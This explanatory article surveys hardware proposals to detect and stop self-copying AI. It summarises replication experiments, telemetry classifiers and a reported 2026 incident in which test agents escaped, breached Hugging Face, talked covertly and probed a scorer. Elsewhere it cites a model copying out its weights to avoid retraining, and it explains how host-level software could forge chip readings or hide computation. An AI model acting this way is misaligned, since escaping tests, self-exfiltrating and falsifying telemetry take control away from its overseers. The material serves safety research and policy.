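# Detecting and stopping self-replicating AI through computer hardware

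## What would it mean for hardware to detect and stop a self-copying AI?

Under hardware control of self-copying AI, computer chips, servers and network equipment could detect when an AI system sets up copies of itself on other machines, and could then halt the machines involved. Nobody has built such a system, but there are proposals, most of them from 2024 to 2026, for putting monitoring and restrictions into the chips that run AI. These were mostly meant to enforce export controls, or to let rival countries check that each keeps an agreement on AI development, rather than to stop self-copying.

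Autonomous replication is when an AI system sets up working copies of itself on other machines without human help. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a technical report on AI risks, includes in its definition everything a complete copy needs: the model's weights, the application code around the model, and the runtime environment (the supporting software that lets the code run). The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it.

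In weight copying, an AI's weights are copied to a new machine and run there. In agent spawning, a looser form of replication, an AI system starts more agent programs that still call a model running elsewhere. Halting the machines that run that model stops all the spawned agents, unless they can switch to another model, but it does not stop a copy with its own weights, which depends only on its new host.

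Researchers have already gotten AI systems to replicate themselves in tests. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports chains of copies across distant machines. It also notes that the UK AI Security Institute tests for self-replication as a precursor to AI systems evading human control, and that past versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks listed self-replication as a capability requiring safeguards.

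### The machines involved

Four parts of an AI server matter here. The accelerator, usually a data-centre GPU, is a chip built to do the enormous number of multiplications a model needs. The host processor is an ordinary computer chip that runs the operating system and, normally, any commands an agent executes on the server. The network card carries data in and out. The management controller is a small separate computer on the server's main board, often with its own network connection. Technicians use it to read temperatures and power draw or to restart a machine whose operating system has frozen.

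When a model's weights are copied to another server, the host processor typically reads them from storage and sends them through the network card. The second server loads them into the memory of its accelerators, which begin to run the model. The first server's accelerators need not be involved, so a monitor that watches only accelerators could miss the transfer and detect the new copy only once it starts running.

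Copying and running an AI model takes little storage and few chips by data-centre standards. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments might lose the ability to restrain AI, puts the weights of the top openly available models at around one terabyte, which fits on one ordinary disk. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, but a cluster of only a few can then run it.

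### Why look beneath the software

Most safeguards on AI systems are software, which a capable agent may be able to change. In the experiments in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), a self-spreading agent modified its own code several times after failing to break in or replicate. The agent ran inside virtual machines, which are simulated computers that a lower layer of software, the hypervisor, keeps separate from the real one. Because the agent controlled everything inside its virtual machine, the researchers did not treat any protection there as a security boundary and put all enforcement in a layer the agent could not reach.

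Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, argue that an agent is useful only if its operator grants it broad privileges, which it could misuse. Ordinary access control assumes that an accountable human started each process, so authorising the human authorises the process. That assumption fails for an agent with aims of its own. Ma and Forzani therefore want limits built into chip circuitry that no software can address.

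Hardware is one way to get beneath an agent, and perhaps not always the cheapest. The worm researchers used a hypervisor and its host services, with no special chip, to create a layer the agent could not reach. Building a feature into a chip also does not by itself put it out of reach. Nvidia's H100 accelerator already has counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses, power use and traffic between chips, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and anyone with access to the firmware (the low-level software stored on the device) can reach them.

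A second, older argument for hardware is that advanced chips are scarce. They are physical objects made by a few companies, while data and algorithms are easy to copy. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so rules aimed at them would affect few other chips. But O'Gara and colleagues have in mind developers who train models on more than 100,000 such chips. A replicating model needs only a handful, so the scarcity argument is weaker in its case.

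### Measure, decide, stop, prove

Any hardware response to replication has to do four jobs, and a proposal that does one well may not help with the others at all.

A detector has to measure signals from the machine, such as power draw, accelerator activity and outgoing traffic, and then judge whether they show replication. A self-copying agent on a rented server might send a terabyte to a second server, which then starts running a model. An engineer who adds a server to a busy chatbot service produces the same sequence of events. The difference is whether someone with authority approved the copy, which physical measurements can't show. Without some record of permission to compare its readings against, a detector would produce many false positives.

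Stopping a self-copying AI can mean anything from slowing a chip to cutting a building's power. Cutting the power is easy but crude. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists unplugging a data centre from its main and backup supplies among its emergency measures, although this also shuts down any unrelated computing in the building. Finer methods include operating licences, which are signed, expiring permissions that a chip needs in order to run.

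The last job is to prove to an outsider, such as a regulator or a rival government, that the machines did stop. For a particular chip, the proof could be an attestation, a statement signed by the hardware about its identity and the software loaded on it. Proof about a model is much harder. Barnett argues that once other states know a model exists, its owner may be unable to show them that every copy is gone, even if that is true. So a hardware system might establish that a thousand listed chips are off, but not whether the model is running on an unlisted one.

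### From export control to kill switches

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and smuggling followed. A year later the Commerce Department asked the public to suggest technical features that could limit the training of large models, and said it might exempt chips with such features from the controls. The first detailed proposals were written in this context.

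*Secure, Governable Chips*, a January 2024 report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, introduced the term "on-chip governance mechanisms". The most promising near-term use it identified was export control. A security module on each chip would check for current firmware and, where required, a current operating licence, and would block the chip from operating if either check failed. CNAS pointed out that much of the technology was already in commercial use. Apple uses it to keep unauthorised applications off iPhones, and Google uses it to check remotely that chips in its data centres are uncompromised. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to harden these features against an attacker with physical access to the chip.

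The RAND Corporation, a research institute, published a companion set of ideas the same year. Under one, a GPU would drop to 1% of its performance when its licence expired. Another would allow fast connections only within a fixed group of chips. By December 2024, such controls were usually called hardware-enabled mechanisms. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) defined these as secure components in AI chips or related hardware that help with policies such as usage restrictions and compliance checks.

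Loss of control over AI first appeared in the hardware literature as a secondary motive. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, proposed sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a guarantee processor, a separate secure processor that monitors the accelerator and enforces agreed rules. They discuss loss of control under its own heading, but the remedies there are caps on training compute and verified tests of what a model can do. They list the feature most useful against replication elsewhere, as a defence against theft and uncontrolled spread. The device could encrypt weights before they leave it, so that only approved devices could decrypt them. A model that copied its encrypted weights to an unapproved machine could not run from them there.

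*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) gives autonomous replication as its example of a capability threshold, a measurable level of ability that triggers a required response such as halting development. The paper catalogues what governments would need for a coordinated halt and sorts the measures into six groups: chip location, chip manufacturing, compute monitoring, monitoring by other means, limits on the spread of models, and control of research. Capability thresholds come first in the compute-monitoring group. The paper also assesses whether each measure would help restrict training, inference (running a finished model) or post-training (further adjusting a trained model).

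A capability threshold concerns what a model could do when evaluators test it, and it requires people to make a decision. Barnett and colleagues do not propose that chips should recognise replication as it happens. They rate the technological readiness of capability thresholds as medium, and that of monitoring or restriction at the data-centre level as high. They give monitoring or restriction through hardware-enabled mechanisms their lowest rating, which is for measures that lack even functional prototypes. Software monitoring gets the same rating, and they add that it may be easier to subvert.

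Public interest rose suddenly in 2026, after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident began during an internal evaluation. "Kill switch" became the popular name for the remedy, although USA Today's *AI 'kill switch' could shut internet* explained that the phrase covers any guardrail that could disrupt an agent, from cutting the power to restraints inside a chip. A bill introduced in Congress two days after the disclosure would require large developers to keep the ability to shut down their own systems. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists a system gaining unauthorised access to its own weights among the events that could trigger an order. The companies themselves have worked mostly on layers of software. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*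 (2026) describes efforts to detect suspicious behaviour, stop agents and shut down the resources they use, since a powerful system runs across many computers and can't be shut off by pulling one plug.

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers, including William Fithian and Wesley Holliday of the University of California, Berkeley, proposed a pause of about ten years in which factories would make only chips that run existing models and cannot efficiently train new ones. These chips could still run a stolen or self-copied model. Holliday told Nautilus, in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, that designers could set the chips to run only approved models, which would block copies of an unapproved one. The chips would still run copies that an approved model made of itself.

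### What exists and what is on paper

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) is the fullest survey of how ready these proposals are. It groups them into 20 mechanisms with three functions: monitoring (finding out what chips are doing), verification (confirming that claims about them are true), and enforcement (constraining or penalising violations). It grades each mechanism on a four-point scale, and some have more than one grade because their simple and hardened versions differ. The last column below applies the grades to replication, which Ansari does not do.

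| Grade | Meaning | Examples | Possible use against replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Production systems or functional prototypes exist | Cloud billing records, power metering, physical inspection, suspending a customer's access | Trace and cut off an account that runs a known copy |
| Near-term | Needs engineering, no fundamental research | Chip registries, software-based location checks, attestation with existing commercial features | Find the chips, and check some of the software on them |
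| Requires R&D | Plausible, but without working prototypes | Tamper-resistant metering on the chip, guarantee processors, built-in off-switches | Halt a chip whatever software it is running |
| Speculative | Concept only | Approval of training runs by several parties, networking limits built into chips | Little, since both target large training runs |

Monitoring, verification and enforcement correspond roughly to measuring, proving and stopping, but no category corresponds to deciding. The nearest entry is workload classification, in which software guesses what kind of job a machine is running from its power, network and memory readings. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures when nobody was trying to fool them. A fresh copy of a model performs inference, but Ansari acknowledges that most of the mechanisms are for training and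 that no comprehensive framework for governing inference exists yet.

The record on guarantee processors is slightly better than the table suggests. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a forum post from early 2026, mentions a successful demonstration of an early prototype in November 2024, but also reports that no project on the design was still active. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes an off-switch for future generations of hardware, with thousands of small security blocks spread across each chip.

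Ansari's grades also assume that the attacker is a company, a well-resourced non-state group or a nation state, any of which may have physical access to the chip. Much of the missing research concerns resistance to drilling, probing and voltage manipulation. An AI system that spreads over a network can't attack a chip physically unless a human helps it. Against such a system, a mechanism that resists only software attacks might be good enough, and it could be ready sooner than the table implies. But it would depend on firmware without exploitable flaws, and the AI system may be skilled at finding such flaws.

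### No design aimed at replication

A search found no published hardware designs whose stated purpose is to detect or stop autonomous replication. The forum post lists autonomous replication among the things that chips might one day monitor, but does not describe how. The worm researchers built containment for a self-replicating agent, including filters that blocked all traffic by default and a cryptographic check meant to prevent the agent from running outside the test environment. They enforced this containment with host software in their own laboratory, and they had written the agent themselves.

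Ma and Forzani come closest, because they treat the AI agent as the adversary and assume it has broad control of the host's software. They propose four adjustable limits on an accelerator's memory system, which would require negligible extra circuitry. In simulations of an Nvidia A100, cutting one of the limited resources to an eighth of its normal level reduced performance by up to 80%. The limits would slow a copy once it was running and give people time to investigate. They would do little to slow the transfer of the weights, which does not depend on the accelerator's speed. Ma and Forzani do not provide a detection method. Their circuit must be triggered either by a classifier on the chip, which would depend on advances in interpreting what models compute, or by a trusted outside authority that has already concluded something is wrong.

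## What does a self-copying AI do to the computers it uses?

A monitor can detect replication only through the changes that replication makes to computers. To copy itself, an AI system has to gain access to another computer, move its weights there, install the software that runs them, start the copy and keep its access. Most hardware proposals focus on the accelerator, which does substantial work only when the copy is running.

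Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, names four observable signals in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*: network scanning, large file transfers, new programs serving a model, and unusual patterns of GPU use. The table sorts these and other signals by stage. The last column is an inference from how servers are built, not an experimental result.

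| Stage | Physical trace | Component that could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining a machine | Connections to many unfamiliar addresses and failed logins, or, for a rented machine, a new customer account | Network card, network switches, login records, the cloud provider's billing system |
| Moving the weights | Long disk reads and heavy outgoing traffic on the old machine; heavy incoming traffic and disk writes on the new one | Storage drives, host processor, network card, switches |
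| Installing software | Smaller downloads, disk writes, new programs | Host processor and its operating system |
| Running the copy | Accelerator memory fills; power draw and heat rise, then follow the workload | Accelerator, management controller, the rack's power meter |
| Keeping access | New accounts and keys, programs that restart, small regular connections to the outside | Operating system, cluster-management software, network card |

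Moving the weights and running the copy leave the largest traces. Qwen3.5-122B, one of the models in Palisade's tests, has about 119 gigabytes of weights, which would take about a quarter of an hour to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Once loaded, they fill roughly three quarters of the memory of two H100 accelerators. This activity would be hard to hide from anyone measuring the machine, but it could look like ordinary work, because engineers routinely move and start models of this size.

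The large outgoing transfer may not happen. In a minority of Palisade's successful runs, the agent noticed that the model was publicly available and downloaded the weights from Hugging Face to the new machine, without any suggestion from the researchers. The old machine then has almost nothing to send. An AI whose developer keeps its weights private cannot do this.

### Where the model runs decides what to stop

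Halting a model stops all the agents that run on it, but once its weights have been copied to other machines, every machine with a working copy has to be stopped. A single remaining copy can start the replication again.

An agent can also get more computing power without installing a model, by sending its requests to one that somebody else runs. In October 2026, the computer security company Symantec reported an agent that does this by recruiting exposed AI systems. The accelerators behind a hijacked model are doing their normal work of serving requests, so halting them would also cut off legitimate users. It is better for the owner to cancel the stolen credentials or close the opening the agent used, and neither needs special hardware.

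Hijacking could also defeat the simple remedy for agent spawning, which is to shut down the original model, because an agent might switch to another model and keep running. *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an independent investigation by Swarm traces from September 2026, found that the agents had tried to query outside language models through Hugging Face. An outside model could be weaker than the original, though, or refuse the work.

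An AI can also set up an agent that runs on a different model. Claude and GPT models can't access their own weights, so in Palisade's tests they installed Qwen's weights on the target computer instead, creating a self-sufficient agent. On an accelerator, this looks the same as weight copying, but a chip that blocked only the original model would still run the new one.

### The early tests

The first measurements tested the skills needed for self-replication separately. RepliBench, a 2025 benchmark from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), covers obtaining resources, getting model weights out of a developer's systems, installing them on new machines and persisting there, but it doesn't test the whole sequence. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% in 15 of the benchmark's 20 task families, where a task counted as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded. AISI measured these skills early because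 it thought the harm, which could range from a persistent spam bot to costly cyberattacks, might be especially difficult to reverse.

Also in 2025, Pan and colleagues at Fudan University gave Qwen2.5-32B, an openly available model, direct access to the target machine, so it did not have to break in. The model produced a working copy of itself in 70% of trials. Both results come from models that are now several generations old, and neither shows whether an AI could get into a machine it had not been given access to.

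### Palisade's experiment

In May 2026, Palisade added the break-in. Most runs used two containers, isolated software environments that stand in for separate computers, on one GPU server. The agent worked in one, and the other held a small web application with one deliberate security flaw. The researchers named the target in a prompt and instructed the agent to get in and set up a working copy of a model and its supporting software. No human helped after that, and a run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests.

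| Model | Weights it installed | Success, leaving out refusals | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (72%) |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |

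Palisade's headline figures exclude runs in which the model refused, which makes a large difference for some models. Excluding those runs is still the sensible choice for measuring ability, because the refusals were inconsistent and anyone who holds an open model's weights can train them away.

The stage at which runs failed matters more for hardware than the overall success rates. Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, gained full control of the target in all 36 of its runs, but moved the weights in only 8 and had a working copy in 2. Opus 4.6, released nine months later, moved the weights in 35 of 36 runs and had a working copy in 29. Nearly all the progress therefore came in moving, installing and starting the copy. The older model's attempts usually failed at these stages without anyone intervening, and these are also the stages that leave the largest traces.

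Palisade also tested whether copies could make further copies. Qwen3.6-27B started on a rented machine in Canada and spread to others in the United States, Finland and India, exploiting a different flaw at each hop. The three hops took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each. The researchers then ended the experiment while the last copy was still working. Across the study, a replication took 30 to 60 minutes. Palisade compares this with the median of ten days that companies take to notice an intrusion, according to the security firm Mandiant. Even if someone read an alarm the next morning, the AI could already have made many generations of copies.

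That comparison assumes that the copies keep succeeding, but most attempts failed. In the larger set of chain tests, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9% of second hops and 6% of third hops, again without refusals. At 6%, a copy needs about 17 attempts on average to produce one successor. The population grows only if each copy has plenty of targets and enough time to keep trying before someone removes it.

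Palisade thinks that the main bottleneck outside the laboratory is probably finding suitable machines. Each must have accelerators with enough memory for the model, be reachable over the network and have a flaw that the agent can exploit. Palisade's experiment skipped this search by telling the agent which machine to target. The group also published a simulator of worldwide spread, which The Decoder describes as assuming that agents hack and spread as effectively as they did in the tests. Its output is therefore an upper bound. Forecasting the spread would require knowing how many suitable machines there are and how well their owners defend them.

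Outside experts raised a similar objection. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that the systems were intentionally vulnerable, and that the experts worried more about criminals automating known techniques than about an uncontrolled AI. Palisade acknowledges that its targets had no web application firewalls, limits on repeated requests or intrusion detection, and that the applications kept login details where real ones rarely do.

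### How much the weak targets still matter

An AISI test from December 2026 partly answers this objection. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reports that the two OpenAI models compromised the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The network was hardened, nobody had planted a way in, and both models did original security research to get through. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, and no model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended network until April.

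The conditions still favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards, no defenders were working against them, and a setup error gave them more initial access than the institute intended. The models were also not asked to replicate, which would have meant finding a server with suitable accelerators, moving a large set of weights to it and starting a copy.

Still, the idea that AI can copy itself only onto weak targets is no longer a general reason for comfort. In separate tests, different models have each done half of the job. Opus 4.6 could reliably install a working model on a machine it had entered, and the Astra models could enter a hardened network. It seems unwise to assume that a model able to enter a hardened network would struggle to install a working model on a machine there. These experiments did not test whether a model can get past defenders who respond, find suitable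 machines at scale or, if it is a closed model, get its own weights out of the company that holds them.

### The Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face happened outside a laboratory and involved hundreds of agents. In its technical report, OpenAI traces the breach to an internal test of hacking ability, for which it had disabled some of its models' safeguards. The agents escaped the test environment and reached the internet on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing workers and took full control of at least one production machine. They went from a single worker to administrator access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

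Hugging Face counted about 17,600 recovered actions over four and a half days, according to its summary, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that most of them failed. The agents read five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the test they were taking. Hugging Face believes they were looking for the test's solutions. METR, which evaluates AI models, sent investigators to OpenAI's premises. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the automated scorer worked. The investigators also found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had been communicating on an improvised message board, and that 700 of them took part in the attack.

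Neither company's account shows that any of this was replication. OpenAI's report describes agents taking credentials, four private code repositories and benchmark files. It does not mention model weights leaving the company, although it does not expressly rule that out. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) does not mention a copied model on the company's machines either. As far as the two accounts show, the models kept running on OpenAI's side while the agents directed small programs elsewhere. Even the term "agent spawning" fits only loosely, because OpenAI's own test runs had started the agents.

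The agents came closest to self-copying when they kept their hold on machines they had entered. *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, by Rohit Hatagale of the security company SecureLayer7, reports that the agents built self-restarting workloads across eleven machines, so deleting the workloads alone would not have stopped them. Hatagale worked from Hugging Face's technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). OpenAI's report confirms that agents created highly privileged workloads in Hugging Face's clusters, but it doesn't mention eleven machines or workloads that restarted themselves. Hatagale's claim is plausible and fits Hugging Face's decision to rebuild the compromised machines. But a program that restarts itself is not a copy of the model. It needs no accelerator and very little power, so a monitor looking for a new model starting up would not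 have detected it.

The alarms that did go off came from other layers. On 27 June, eleven days before the agents reached the internet, a security tool at OpenAI detected scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to the hacking test and saw that agents were using a software-package server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. Another alert came on 5 July, after the agents overloaded that server and it failed. The alert that led to the shutdown, on 19 July, concerned unusual requests to the system that manages identities and permissions. At Hugging Face, an AI system that sifts security logs first connected the signs of a break-in.

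None of these alarms depended on accelerator readings. Such readings would probably have added little, because OpenAI's accelerators were running a test that OpenAI had ordered. The June alert also worked as intended. A tool detected the behaviour, and people identified the cause and decided to let the test continue. Better sensors would not have changed that decision, though a rule that halted the test automatically might have.

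OpenAI needed days to fully shut down its own model, even though it had full authority over both the model and the machines it ran on. The alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began ending the test runs at 17:37. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all workloads of the model family by 23 July, and it locked the weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and inference of the model that had driven the attack. On 29 July it found and shut down another version from the same family, which was still running with little traffic.

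Stopping a model also did not remove what its agents had left behind. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found key material from the earlier activity in OpenAI's storage and used it to regain administrator access. These agents had not taken part in the original break-in and did not need to repeat it.

### Copies that nobody owns

OpenAI at least knew which machines to search. METR's 2024 paper *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* treats AI agents that acquire their own resources and evade shutdown as a separate class of threat. METR thought it would be impractical to shut down hidden clusters of such agents. Palisade similarly concluded from its own experiments that there is no longer a single off switch once agents have left their original machines and begun to spread.

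An agent with money could rent servers, which would avoid the bottleneck of finding vulnerable ones. Palisade estimates that the single A100 needed to run Qwen3.6-27B costs $1 to $2 an hour, and the two H100s needed for Qwen3.5-122B cost $5 to $8 an hour together. A copy running on the A100 would have to earn $24 to $48 a day to pay for its own machine. Renting leaves no trace of a break-in, but it creates a customer account and a payment, which a cloud provider can look up and cancel. An agent running on privately owned hardware would leave no such account or payment.

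An AI system that could do any of this would not necessarily try it unprompted. Palisade instructed the models to replicate. It reports that AISI has seen no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, even though the success rate AISI measures rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. Other researchers have created circumstances that provoked attempts. Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models control of a computing cluster and put them under operational pressure, and more than half of the models tried to replicate. Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) trained Claude 3 Opus on documents describing how Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied out its weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the comparison group. The agents in the Hugging Face incident were exceptionally persistent, but neither company reports that they tried to copy their weights,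 perhaps because OpenAI was already supplying all the computing they needed.

AI developers' own policies now give self-replication less weight. Anthropic first demoted autonomous replication from a trigger for stricter safeguards to a checkpoint, then in 2026 stopped listing it among the triggers. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer delays a release.

METR is pessimistic about hidden clusters because they are hard to find. Chips that stopped working when their permission expired would shut down a hidden cluster without anyone having to find it, but only if the cluster were made up of such chips. The accelerators already in use lack this feature and would keep running whatever the people or AIs controlling them loaded.

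## Can measurements from chips and servers tell replication from ordinary work?

Chips and servers already produce many measurements of their own operation, called telemetry, which software can use to tell AI training from other work quite accurately. Recognising replication is much harder because a copied model mostly runs inference, which looks like any customer's inference on an accelerator. There seem to be no detectors built for replication, so the evidence has to come from detectors built for other purposes, such as enforcing limits on training or catching malware and illicit cryptocurrency mining.

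### What operators can measure today

An Nvidia accelerator reports its utilisation, memory use, power draw, temperature, clock speeds and traffic with the host through a standard software library. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) found that reading nine of these values once a second did not measurably slow the chip. Reading the finer counters of operations, memory accesses and traffic between chips can slow programs a lot, and with one Nvidia profiling tool they took 13 to 54 times as long to run. *NVBleed* (2025), a paper on attacks through GPU links, points out that counters can also leak secrets about other users' work. A provider therefore can't simply open them to everyone.

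*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a study of how cloud companies could help regulate AI, reports that these companies already log each customer's hardware and hours for billing, and power and network use for maintenance.

| Measurement | Who can normally read it | Could software on the machine falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator utilisation, memory, power and temperature | The machine's user; for rented machines, often the cloud provider too | Yes, if it controls the host |
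| Accelerator operations, memory accesses and link traffic | Anyone with the vendor's profiling tools and enough privileges | Yes, if it controls the host |
| Host processor counters | Privileged software on the host | Yes, if it controls the host |
| Server power and temperature | The data centre's operator, through the management controller | Only by taking over the controller as well |
| Power at the rack or the accelerator's supply cable | The operator, or an inspector with a separate meter | No, but it can change the work to change the power drawn |
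| Billing and job records | The cloud provider | Not as a customer; an intruder with administrator access might |

The entries on management controllers and intruders are inferences from how this equipment works. The warning about accelerators comes from *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026), which notes that privileged host software can reset, forge or suppress the counters, and that even the H100 has no sealed log.

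The reliability of the readings therefore depends on how the AI got the machine. If it rents a virtual machine, the provider can read the accelerator from a layer the AI does not control. If it breaks in and takes over the host, as agents did in Palisade's experiments, it could replay earlier readings while a new model runs. Signed measurements could prevent some of this, but only if the hardware protects the whole path from the sensor to the signature.

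Researchers can also measure a chip without trusting its counters. Monfared and colleagues send it puzzles and time the answers, which arrive late if the chip is busy with something else. This uses extra power and shows how busy the chip is, but not what it is doing. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cable of an H200 accelerator and took ten million samples a second. Their method requires physical access to every accelerator. Meters further away are easier to install but lose detail. *Bit2Watt* (2026), a study of GPU power patterns, found that a pattern visible at the GPU became smoother in readings taken further away.

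### How a classifier learns to recognise a job

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, give a clear example of workload classification on an MIT supercomputer:

1. They ran 3,430 jobs whose content they knew and labelled each one. Every job trained a neural network from one of ten families, which they divided into 26 classes.
2. They recorded seven readings from each accelerator, including utilisation, memory use, temperature and power. One minute gave 540 samples of each reading, or 3,780 numbers.
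3. They compressed these into 28 numbers, which describe how much each reading varied and how closely each pair rose and fell together.
4. They gave 80% of the recordings, with their labels, to a learning algorithm. The best results usually came from a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote on the answer.
5. They tested the result on the remaining 20%.

The random forest classified jobs correctly 93% of the time when given a minute of data from the middle of a job, but only 82% of the time when given the first minute. Tang and colleagues suggest that loading and preparing data may look much the same whichever network follows. This would make it harder to catch a copy as it starts.

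Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022), in *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*, raised the accuracy on these jobs to just over 95% by summarising each job's full duration. Ansari cites this figure for recognising AI training, but every job was AI training, and the classifier only had to identify which network each job was training. It was not tested on telling AI training from other work, or on disguised jobs. Weiss and colleagues also split the data by accelerator, so recordings from one large job could land in both the training and test sets, which may have made the test easier.

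Later studies have addressed the more useful question of whether a chip is training a model at all. Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU, including training, inference, scientific computing and cryptocurrency mining. Their classifier was 98.2% accurate, with a false-positive rate of 3.06%. Over five rounds, they then devised ways to disguise training and retrained the classifier to detect them. It usually detected disguises that were not in its training data, but it missed the hardest one more than half the time. Gargiulo and Kulp used five seconds of power data to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work, with 97% accuracy on models that were not in their classifier's training data. They also tested disguises and detected most of them, though on only one accelerator.

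Both methods rely on steps that happen in training but not in inference. Training takes about three times as much computation as inference for each piece of text, because the system must also calculate how to change the weights. It then updates them, and Gargiulo and Kulp found that this brief step, which depends mostly on memory speed, distinguished training most clearly. A copied model that only runs inference does not calculate or make these changes to its weights.

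### A copied model looks like a customer's model

To find a copy, a detector would have to tell one inference job from another, which neither of these studies attempted. A language model first reads the prompt, which draws more power, and then writes its answer, which is limited mainly by memory speed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that these two stages could give inference a recognisable pattern. Rahman and Tajdari describe WAVE, a system that used the slow profiling tool to tell families of inference jobs apart with 87% to 93% accuracy.

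Even identifying the exact model would often not distinguish replication from ordinary work. Palisade's agents installed Qwen models, which anyone may download and run, so a new Qwen server is not suspicious in itself. Identification would be much more useful for a model whose developer keeps the weights private, because signs of it running on an accelerator outside the developer's approved data centres would be reason enough to investigate. Nobody appears to have tested whether accelerator readings can identify such a model.

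Copying a model's weights usually doesn't involve the accelerator, and even a transfer that starts there can be easy to miss. *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller* (2026) describes a test in which a program repeatedly moved a one-gigabyte block of data out of an accelerator's memory. The chip drew 33.6 watts during the test, less than the 44.6 watts it drew when idle, so an alarm for unusually heavy use would have missed the transfers. The paper concludes that a detector must combine the low power reading with the traffic reading. Network equipment is a more promising place to look for a transfer.

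Another approach is to compare a program with a recording of its normal behaviour. *ShadowScope* (2025) describes a GPU monitor that does this and raises an alarm when the two differ. It estimates that the extra circuits would add less than 0.3% to the chip's power use. Such a monitor might catch an intruder's model on a server that should run only one known program, but it would not catch an approved model that had copied itself to a second machine with the same software, because the copy would behave as expected.

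A copy could also share an accelerator with legitimate work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden computation a perfectly accurate, trusted power meter could miss. The meter measures energy, but the energy needed for each operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. The energy measurement gives this limit:

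hidden operations ≤ [(*r*_high − *r*_low) × declared operations + spare overhead energy] ÷ *r*_hidden

Here *r*_high and *r*_low are the most and least energy that a declared operation could plausibly use, and *r*_hidden is the least energy that a hidden operation could possibly use. A cheating operator runs the declared work with as little energy as possible and uses the energy saved for hidden work, which must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free.

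With only a power meter, the worst-case limit on hidden work on A100 accelerators was 1.16 times the maximum work the machine could have done in the declared number format. The limit can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster format. This rules out very little, although hiding that much may not be achievable. A schedule that Kimpson and colleagues tested hid at least 0.41 times the maximum. With the strictest extra checks, which include rerunning the declared work, the limit fell to 0.059 times the maximum.

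Even that may leave enough capacity to run an agent. A model needs roughly two operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, it writes. 5.9% of an A100's arithmetic capacity would therefore let a model with 27 billion parameters, the size of the smaller one in Palisade's tests, write about 340 tokens a second. The real figure would be lower because fetching the weights from memory also uses energy. The model would also have to fit in memory alongside the legitimate job. But an agent can do useful work at a small fraction of that speed.

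### What malware and cryptomining detectors achieve

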